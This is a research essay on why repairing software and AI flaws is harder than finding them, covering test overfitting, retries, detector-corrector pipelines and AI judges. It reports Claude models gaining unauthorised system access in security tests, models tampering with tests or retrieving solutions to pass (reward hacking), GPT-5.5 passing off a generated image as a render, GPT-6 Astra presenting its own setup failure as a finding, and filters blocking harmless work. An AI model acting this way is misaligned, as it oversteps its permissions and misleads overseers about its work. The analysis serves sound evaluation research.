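Retraining can make a model less useful, just as a software patch can break a feature. Chen and colleagues rejected any repair that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Still, instruction-following scores fell in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. These repairs passed the check because the tests were too short to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

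Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but all ten together probably aren't. If the repairs had no effect, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and the chance of all ten falling would be 1 in 1,024. Some of the repairs started from the same model, so the results aren't fully independent and the true chance is somewhat higher. A developer who checked each repair separately would have seen no clear evidence of harm.

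Over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests, is a well-known side effect of safety training. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any repair that increased it or made the model more aware of being tested.

Filters have a similar drawback. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that pass some requests, including many about cybersecurity, to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filters sometimes catch harmless requests, and reports that they act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both justified and mistaken interventions, so the share of harmless requests affected is unknown.

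Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the filters on the next version, Fable 5.1, intervene by mistake less often than Fable 5's did at launch. They still act more often than the filters on another Claude model, Opus 5, and Anthropic chose to keep blocking some harmless uses because the new model is better at hacking.

The filters' effect on performance is unusually easy to measure here, because Anthropic also offers approved users the same model with looser filters, as Mythos 5.1. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the filters intervened in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Both versions have identical weights, so the filters remove nothing from the model itself.

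### Faults that Anthropic already knew about

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident a few days later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards.

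The company had therefore found these faults well before they contributed to real incidents. This doesn't show that a particular repair failed, and the models were deliberately running without their cybersecurity filters. But the faults evidently remained after the company described them in a system card. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of the uncertainty these incidents created.

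In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from the head of an Anthropic research team, not an experimental result. It carries some weight because Anthropic has good reason to want its training to work, and because Lindsey was writing seven months after Kutasov and colleagues reported more encouraging results. The judgement is compatible with those results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious repair generalised poorly.

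Lindsey's team now prioritises finding the causes of unwanted behaviour by examining what happens inside the model, partly because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so auditors who read only what a model writes may miss more faults, both when they first look for them and when they check whether a repair worked.

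## Why is fixing a different problem from finding?

A single bad input proves that a flaw exists, but a correct fix has to work for every input the program will meet. This logical difference explains why fixes are hard to confirm, but not why they should be hard to write. Experiments support two further explanations. Repeated attempts help less when the check is weak, and systems that optimise against tests often produce superficial fixes. There is less evidence that fixers fail because they don't know what the program's owners want. Even so, agents often do better at fixing than at finding, probably because a large program is hard to search, but that explanation rests mostly on comparisons between different benchmarks.

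### One bad input against all inputs

One 40-character name that crashes the badge program proves it has a flaw. A patch that handles this name and a thousand others might still fail on the next. The computer scientist Dijkstra (1972) wrote in *The Humble Programmer* that testing is an effective way to show the presence of bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception. If a function has a limited number of possible inputs, testing all of them proves that it has no bugs. This seldom helps in practice. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible names of 20 lowercase letters, and testing a billion per second would take more than 600 billion years.

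Dijkstra's alternative was to develop a program together with a proof that it is correct. For a small patch, the reasoning can be easy. If `store_name` never copies more than 20 characters, no name can overwrite the badge number. A correct patch can therefore be easy to write even though it must handle every input, but that requirement makes it hard to recognise from test results. This fits the evidence on AI patches, which usually stop the known crash but often fail a stricter check.

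A finder's verdict that a program is safe is also a claim about every input, and tests can't prove it either. But each flaw a finder proves counts as a success, so it can be useful without ever showing that a program is safe.

### Why retries help finders more

A finder can try many times and keep whatever passes a cheap check, such as whether the program crashes. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

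*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* = 2% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A finder that fails on 98% of its tries can still find most flaws if there is enough compute for many tries. Fuzzers are an extreme case, since each input they generate is very unlikely to cause a crash.

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that the tries are independent. Real tries are correlated because some flaws are much harder than others. Suppose a finder has a 4% chance per try on half of the flaws and no chance on the rest. Its average chance per try is still 2%, but 100 tries will find only about 49% of the flaws.

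In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama 3 8B, a small open model, solved an average of 27% of 128 mathematics problems per attempt. By the formula, ten attempts should solve 96%, but the model's success rates on the individual problems give only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of them. Repair attempts are correlated too. On CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of the time on a single attempt. Four independent attempts at equally hard tasks would succeed at least once in about 99% of cases, but the actual figure was 79.2%.

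A fixer can also retry, but a weak check limits how much it gains. Suppose 40% of a fixer's attempts are correct, 20% are wrong but pass the tests, and 40% fail the tests. The fixer keeps the first patch that passes. Let *p* be the 40% and *f* the 20%. If the tests never reject a correct patch, Iyengar's formula for the chance of ending up with a correct one after at most *n* attempts simplifies to

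*p/(p + f) × (1 − (1 − p − f)ⁿ)*

| Attempts allowed | Correct patch, if the check catches every error | Correct patch, with the weak check | Wrong patch accepted, with the weak check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 56% | 28% |
| 5 | 92% | 66% | 33% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 67% | 33% |

With the weak check, more attempts cannot raise the success rate above *p/(p + f)*, which is 67% here. When a finder checks for a crash, *f* is close to zero, so the limit is close to 100% for any flaw the finder has some chance of triggering.

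Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) confirmed the effect on short programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Models retried until their code passed a basic set of tests, then the researchers ran a much larger set. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the first set but failed the second. As a result, some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by a stronger model, however often they tried.

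When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted points for accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for extra attempts. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be harder, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. The models they tested are old, but this limit on useful attempts applies to any model whose wrong answers sometimes pass the check. It doesn't apply when a program checks formal proofs, because a wrong proof can't pass.

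Shi and colleagues found that a larger budget helps agents much more with finding flaws than with patching them, which fits this explanation. This is weak support, though, because the patching score was already high and a longer run isn't the same as many separate attempts. Finders also lose much of their advantage when a flaw doesn't cause a crash, because someone then has to judge each report, and OpenAI's code critics reported more nonexistent bugs as they caught more real ones.

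### The code doesn't say what its owners want

*Intent Formalization* (2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. Nothing in the badge program shows whether the organisers would rather shorten a long name or refuse it. A finder doesn't need to know this, because hardly anyone wants a crash, but a fixer has to choose what the program should do instead. The defensive patch for PHP's `range()` failed for this reason.

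A finder also has to know what the owners intended to recognize some flaws. BountyBench includes a web platform where any user could delete another user's project. The deletion worked without an error, and was a flaw only because the owners didn't want strangers to have that power.

Programmers can often infer what code is meant to do by reading the rest of it, and *Agentic AI for Software* (2025) describes agents that do the same. The inference is uncertain even for people. Wu and colleagues review an experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, five to a patch. All five agreed on only 118 (62%). These developers didn't maintain the projects, but asking a project's owner may not settle what the code should do either. The Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that people often can't fully state what they want until they see an example of it going wrong.

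The most direct test of whether missing intent causes failed repairs comes from Wang and Huang (2026), in *Project Prometheus*. It used 680 bugs from Java projects:

1. A fixer based on a Qwen model received the code and a failing test, and could edit only the main file that the developers had changed. It repaired 520 bugs.
2. For the other 160, a Gemini model wrote a specification, a short description of what the program should do in particular situations. For the testing library Mockito, for example, it said that a certain component must load even if another library, JUnit, is absent.
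3. The researchers checked that the original program violated each specification and that the developers' repaired version satisfied it.
4. The same fixer tried again with the specification and repaired 119 of the 160 bugs (74%).

This suggests that a clear statement of intent helps a lot, but the experiment overstates what an agent could achieve by itself. Checking the specifications against the developers' fix used information that a real fixer lacks. The Gemini model also analysed the cause of each failure before writing the specification, so it may have passed on a diagnosis as well as the intent. And the fixer had a second attempt at each of the 160 bugs, so it might have repaired some without a specification.

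### What happens when tests stand in for intent

Most repair systems use tests as a substitute for the owners' intentions. In 2009, Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues described an influential early example, later known as GenProg, in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*. It needs at least one test that the program fails and others that it passes. It then works roughly like breeding:

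1. It makes many copies of the program and randomly deletes, inserts or swaps statements, mostly in code that runs during the failing test. Inserted statements come from elsewhere in the same program.
2. It runs the tests on each copy and favours the copies that pass more of them.
3. It combines and changes these copies again, and stops when one passes every test.
4. It removes any changes that the successful copy doesn't need.

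Weimer and colleagues knew that a single test wouldn't be enough to check a repair. Their example program calculates the largest number that divides two others, but it never stops if the first number is 0. For 0 and 55, it should print 55 and stop. A change that makes the program always print the second number and stop would pass this test, but for 1071 and 1029 it would print 1029 instead of 21. Adding the second pair as a test rules out that change.

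A later evaluation reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the patches gave the right output even on the tests that GenProg had used. Some of the test scripts had checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. GenProg had correctly fixed only two bugs. Of the 110 patches that did pass the tests, 104 amounted to deleting part of what the program did, and some patches introduced new security flaws.

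Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to show how little GenProg's search had contributed. Kali found correct patches for three bugs and test-passing patches for 27, compared with two and 18 for GenProg. When they corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly, it produced no patches. Better tests stopped the bad patches but didn't help GenProg find correct ones, either because the changes it could make didn't include them or because its search was too inefficient.

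The same year, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues tested GenProg and a similar tool on 998 faulty versions of small student programs. Each program had two independent sets of tests, one to guide the repair and one to judge it. The patches often overfitted, meaning they passed the first set but broke behaviour that only the second set checked. Tests that covered more of the program led to better patches, which is good experimental evidence that test quality affects repair quality. The tools did no worse than the students, who also overfitted when they fixed their own programs.

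Language models start from a much better guess than GenProg's random changes, but they can also overfit. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models revised their patches after seeing the results of AI-generated tests. The patches that passed were then checked against hidden tests.

| Model | Stage | Passed the generated tests | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
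| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision increased the number of patches that passed both kinds of test by eight for Claude and nine for GPT-4o. But it also increased the number that passed only the generated tests, by 14 and 13, so passing those tests became a slightly less reliable sign that a patch was good. The changes are small and both models are old.

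Developers often train coding models by rewarding patches that pass tests. Le and colleagues argue that every wrong patch that passes teaches the model to write similar ones, but they didn't test this claim.

The Qwen Team filtered out training tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, and monitored how the model reached its answers to catch shortcuts such as looking up the published solution or tampering with the tests. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the model passed through shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it passed legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

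These results show that the choice of reward strongly affects whether a model learns to cheat, but cheating isn't the same as writing a shallow patch. The team analyzed one model's attempts at training tasks and found signs of overfitting to visible tests in about 30% of them. These attempts passed less often than average (51.6% compared with 60.0%), while attempts that retrieved a solution passed more often (72.3%). The reward may therefore have encouraged looking up answers more than shallow patching. This is only a correlation, though, and the overfitted attempts may have passed less often because the model overfitted mainly on harder tasks.

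### Why a located error is often easy to fix

On most security benchmarks, agents do better at fixing than finding, even though these explanations mostly suggest that fixing should be harder. The likely reason is that fixing requires less searching. In CyberGym-E2E, a typical fix changes only a few lines of a very large program. Once an agent knows roughly where the flaw is, it has far less code to consider.

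A crash log removes much of the search for the code to change. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* cites an earlier finding that about 60% of fixes change a function on the crash stack, the log's list of the function calls that led to the crash. Tyen and colleagues found that knowing where an error is also helps with correcting written reasoning.

But the right location isn't always enough. The same vulnerability study looked at 24 flaws that an older tool, PatchAgent, had failed to repair in ten attempts each:

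- In nine cases, it never found or examined the right place.
- In nine, it looked at the right line but then edited code elsewhere, apparently distracted by irrelevant material.
- In six, it stayed at the right line but its patches didn't compile or didn't stop the crash.

In 15 of the 24 cases, the tool had found the right place and still failed. The researchers chose these flaws because PatchAgent couldn't fix them, so the numbers don't show how common each problem is. They also defined the right place as the one the developers changed, although a good fix can sometimes go elsewhere.

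The researchers then built Kumushi, an agent that generates many variations of the crashing input and uses them to rank the functions most likely to contain the cause. Kumushi and OpenAI's Codex did about equally well on every automatic check, but expert review found a difference in quality that the checks had missed. For 144 flaws that both agents had patched plausibly, experts compared the patches without knowing which agent had written them. They preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and rated the other 37 pairs as equal. This supports the idea that locating the cause more accurately leads to better repairs, although the two agents differ in other ways too.

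If AI models are often better at fixing problems than finding them because finding takes a lot of searching, that advantage should shrink or disappear when there is little to search. On average it did in VIBEPASS, which used short puzzle programs, but Gemini 3 Flash was still better at fixing. VIBEPASS and the security benchmarks use different models, flaws and checks, so comparing them can't show that program size is the cause.

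## What happens when one model finds flaws and another corrects them?

Having one model find flaws and another fix them works best when each catches mistakes the other would miss. AI models that write code fail on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance, so a second model probably adds less protection than you would expect from its own score. Repair systems with a separate reviewer do better than single agents. But when no test exists and a model has to judge a proposed fix by reading it, the best models do little better than guessing.

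Developers build pipelines in which one model finds flaws and another corrects them because AI systems can produce more work than people have time to check. The detector reads each output and flags any that look wrong. The corrector revises the flagged outputs, and a checker, either another model or a person, may review the result before anyone uses it.

### A thousand replies

Suppose the conference chatbot drafts 1,000 replies to visitors, and 100 of them contain a mistake. All the figures in this example are invented. The detector has a recall of 80%, so it flags 80 of the flawed replies and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 sound replies, or 45. The corrector rewrites all 125 flagged replies. It fixes 70% of the 80 flawed ones (56) and leaves 24 wrong. It also damages 10% of the 45 sound ones, or 4.5 on average.

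| Pipeline | Missed | Flagged but still wrong | Damaged | Flawed replies left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | – | 100 |
| As described | 20 | 24 | 4.5 | 48.5 |
| With perfect recall | 0 | 30 | 4.5 | 34.5 |
| With perfect correction of flagged flaws | 20 | 0 | 4.5 | 24.5 |

The pipeline removes about half of the flaws. Better correction would help more than better detection here, because the corrector's 70% is lower than the detector's 80%. The result for perfect recall is also optimistic, since it assumes the 20 missed flaws are no harder to fix than the others. If the corrector fixed only 40% of those 20, about 40 flawed replies would remain.

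A pipeline can also make things worse. Let *b* be the share of outputs that are flawed, *r* the recall and *c* the share of flagged flaws that the corrector fixes. Let *f* be the share of sound outputs that the detector flags by mistake, and *d* the share of those that the corrector damages. The pipeline removes more flaws than it introduces if

*b × r × c > (1 − b) × f × d*

In the example, the pipeline removes 56 flaws and introduces 4.5. This balance depends heavily on how common flaws are. If only five of the 1,000 replies were wrong, the same detector and corrector would fix about three and damage about five. The break-even point is about nine flawed replies in 1,000. GPT-4 lost accuracy for a similar reason when it reviewed its own mathematics answers, nearly all of which were already correct. A pipeline that improves a weak model's output may therefore worsen a stronger model's output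 unless it also raises fewer false alarms.

The inequality counts every flaw equally. If the corrector turns a clumsy but harmless reply into one that wrongly promises a nut-free lunch, that error could outweigh many small improvements.

### Failed corrections that look finished

In the example, the 875 replies that the detector didn't flag contain 20 mistakes, a rate of about 2%. The 125 rewritten replies contain between 28 and 29, a rate of about 23%. A rewritten reply is about ten times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, but somebody who knows only that a model reviewed and corrected the rewritten reply might trust it more.

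One remedy is to record which outputs the pipeline changed. A person who reread only the 125 rewritten replies would see 59% of the remaining mistakes while doing an eighth of the reading.

The corrector can also get a reply past the detector without fixing the mistake. Suppose a reply gives a visitor the wrong time for the opening talk, and the detector flags the error. The corrector changes the reply to "The talk takes place in the morning." The visitor still doesn't know when to arrive, but the detector may pass the new reply because it no longer contains a false statement.

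Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom design task in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model without surface textures. GPT-5.5 also supplied an attractive picture of the room, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model. A checker that looked only at the picture could easily have approved the work.

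The same problem occurs in code. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues review, revising patches to pass AI-generated tests added more bad patches than good ones.

The example also treats the two models' mistakes as unrelated. Suppose the conference website still has an old programme that lists the talk at 10, and both models rely on it. The detector won't flag 10 as an error. If it flags the reply for another reason, the corrector will leave the wrong time in place.

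### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Engineers have studied shared mistakes for decades because of N-version programming, a method for making software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the result that most of them produce. The method works best when the versions fail on different inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs that people had written independently often failed on the same inputs.

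Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same is true of AI in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems, in five programming languages and with three kinds of instruction. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared which tests the remaining programs failed. If one program fails four of ten tests and another fails five, they should share two failures on average by chance. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts, and about 72% did on tests with extreme or unusual inputs.

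The researchers then simulated votes among three or five programs. With three, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.90, only 43% of the gain they calculated for programs that fail independently.

| Programs in the vote | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
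| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in the same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from the same kind of instruction | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Using different models helped most, while changing the instructions, even to request an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. This suggests that a developer who runs one model twice, once as the writer and once as a "strict reviewer", gets much less than two independent opinions. The choice of models also matters, since failures overlapped least between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash and most between pairs of weaker models. Stronger models tended to fail in distinctive ways, but each repeated its own failures consistently.

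Part of the overlap comes from hard tests rather than similarity between models. The calculation assumes that all tests are equally hard, but almost any program will fail a very hard one. Nogueira and colleagues analysed the unusual inputs separately to reduce this problem, but that can't have eliminated it. The cause may not matter much for a pipeline, since a mistake that both models miss goes uncorrected either way.

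The results don't directly measure how a detector and a corrector would overlap, because the models wrote programs rather than reviewing each other's work. Most were also small or old by late 2026. A model might recognise a mistake in someone else's program that it would have made itself. Tsui's experiment with written reasoning gives little reason to expect this, since models seldom caught their own uncorrected errors even when these appeared to be someone else's.

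*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that extra versions are still useful when their failures are correlated, though less so than in the ideal case. In the chatbot example, a second detector with 80% recall would catch 16 of the 20 mistakes that the first one missed if the two were independent. If it caught only ten because of shared failures, it would still halve the number of missed mistakes.

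### Models as judges of their own work

A checker may also judge work by the same standards as the corrector. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models weren't less biased towards their own output, and some were more biased. Replacing the checker with a stronger model therefore may not remove the bias.

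The research group Epoch AI found the same preference on practical work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported results in November for six recent models on tasks that Epoch's staff normally do. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. If the same model writes a correction and then decides whether to accept it, this bias could let a poor correction through. It could also lead the model to replace a person's good correction with its own worse one.

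In Epoch's previous round of tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the conclusions would have had little reason to suspect the setup.

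### A reviewer who can't see the fixer's reasoning

A fixer's explanation can mislead a reviewer. In the badge program, the fixer might write that a bad number in `print_badge` causes the crash and that its patch now checks for one. A reviewer who believes this may confirm that the check works and never look at `store_name`, where the overflow happens. Hiding the explanation forces the reviewer to work from the code and the test results.

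Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviRepair*, built this separation into a system for repairing vulnerabilities:

1. A coordinating agent reads the vulnerability report and treats its claims as guesses to test.
2. Three agents investigate separately. One traces whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw, another tries to reproduce it, and the third works out which inputs the patch must block and which features it must preserve.
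3. An evidence reviewer looks for gaps and contradictions, partly by running the reproduction again. It follows the rule that "agreement among agents is not evidence", and sends doubtful findings back to the agent responsible.
4. A fixer writes a patch from the approved diagnosis and runs it against a list of attacks and legitimate uses.
5. A patch reviewer receives the diagnosis, the results and the changed lines, but not the fixer's reasoning. It approves the patch or returns it with its objections.

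The researchers compared EviRepair with two general coding agents, Codex and OpenCode. They ran each system on the same three models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-27B), with up to five hours for each task and no internet access. A patch counts as a success if it passes the benchmark's hidden tests. The scores below are averages over the three models.

| System | PatchEval (230 tasks) | SEC-bench (300 tasks) |
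|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70.0% | 62.6% |
| OpenCode | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| EviRepair | 79.1% | 93.1% |

EviRepair beat the better of the two agents, Codex and OpenCode, by about 7 percentage points on PatchEval and 10 on SEC-bench. The paper's abstract gives average improvements of 16.37% and 40.33%, but these are the sums of EviRepair's leads over the two agents. The average leads are about 8 and 20 points.

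In a further experiment with GLM-5.2 on PatchEval, the full system solved 168 of the 230 tasks. Using a single agent for diagnosis reduced this by nine tasks, and using one for patching reduced it by 12. Using one agent for everything reduced it by 28, more than the other two losses combined. Yilian Shi and colleagues explain that each of the two independent checks can catch an error the other has missed.

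That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much hiding the fixer's reasoning contributes, because the single-agent versions also lose the division of labour and the shorter, more focused information that each agent works with. To measure the effect of hiding the reasoning, researchers would have to let the patch reviewer read it in half of the runs and keep everything else the same.

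The reviewer is also less independent than it appears. The same language model plays every role in a run, and the fixer and the patch reviewer both work from the same diagnosis, which the patching stage can't revise. If the diagnosis places the flaw in `print_badge`, the reviewer may approve a patch there even if the flaw is elsewhere. Relying on one diagnosis that centres on a single cause may partly explain why EviRepair solved none of the few PatchEval tasks whose official fix changed four or more files.

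On PatchEval, the system helped weaker models more. It beat the better of the other agents by 8.3 points with Qwen3.8-27B, the smallest model, but by only 1.3 points with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which already did well without it. The SEC-bench results show no such trend. Strong models may do much of this checking without separate reviewers, so reviewers would add less as models improve, but three models are too few to establish that.

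### Can AI judge a remedy before anyone tries it?

EviRepair's reviewers can run the program and observe the result, but many proposed remedies can't be checked this way. For example, if a company finds that its model deceives users and has two research plans for addressing the deception, someone has to choose between them before either has produced results.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models make this kind of choice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote short proposals for AI safety research. For each question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose raters were strongly confident. The model being tested sees both proposals in a pair and has to pick the one the researchers preferred.

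Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models for practical tasks at the time, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Luck could explain all but a few of the models' scores.

With 92 pairs, a model that guessed every time would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is only weak evidence of skill. The gap between Fable 5 and the human researchers is harder to explain by chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, which suggests that strong practical skills don't guarantee good research judgement.

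Baig and colleagues estimated the human figure by taking each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher who wasn't in the discussion behind the label. In the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals, agreement with the label was 83%. Both figures are for clear cases. Before discussion and without filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so people also find most of these choices difficult.

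The labels record what researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have worked, so a model could disagree with the researchers and be right. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Models did better on some comparisons, with Fable 5 scoring 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to pay too much attention to how closely each one addressed it.

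Choosing a research plan is much harder than checking a patch. One AI judge of patches agreed with a careful human reading in 85% of cases. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied beat human experts at repairing known faults, but they had the advantage of being able to measure every method they tried. A pipeline can therefore rely much more on an AI checker that can test a correction than on one that can only read it.

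The difficulty extends to finished work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for freelance projects that opens the files in ordinary applications and inspects them as a client would. The organisation calibrated the judge on earlier models but still concluded that it needed human judges.

### Is detection useful without a reliable corrector?

Better detection can help even if AI corrections remain unreliable, because people can make the corrections themselves. In the chatbot example, a person who replaced the AI corrector would read 125 replies instead of 1,000. If that person fixed 95% of the flawed ones and damaged none of the others, 24 mistakes would remain, half as many as with the corrector. People also often know what the system's owners want, while a model may have to guess.

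Experiments support the first part of this argument. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, AI critiques helped participants find more planted flaws. In OpenAI's CriticGPT study, people working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. These studies measured how well people found faults but didn't track whether they then fixed them. Mozilla's record month of Firefox fixes is better evidence that people can fix the problems AI finds, at least in an organisation with enough staff.

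The opposing view is that a detector without a dependable corrector mostly creates work for people. The backlog at open-source projects is the clearest example. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about AI work in general. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the best models in their October tests, met 65% of Epoch's requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work had an employee submitted it. Somebody still has to "evaluate and fix each mistake", which can use up much of the time the AI saved.

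A detector can also give people a false sense of security. Suppose the organisers used to skim every reply and caught half of the 100 mistakes. If they stop skimming once the pipeline is running, the number of flawed replies that reach visitors falls only from 50 to about 48. They may believe they have added a check when they have replaced one with another that is hardly better.

The workload argument is weaker when people can choose what to read. Someone with time for only 50 replies would find about five mistakes by picking replies at random, but about 32 by picking from the flagged ones. The other flagged replies would have to wait, and whether that matters depends on what happens in the meantime. The organisers can hold back a chatbot's reply and send the visitor to the help desk. Holding back all 125 flagged replies would leave only 20 mistakes among those that go out, but would also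 withhold 45 good replies. Software that millions of people already use, however, keeps running while a vulnerability report waits, and an attacker may find the same flaw.

Better AI corrections may save people little time until they are good enough to use without checking each one. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.
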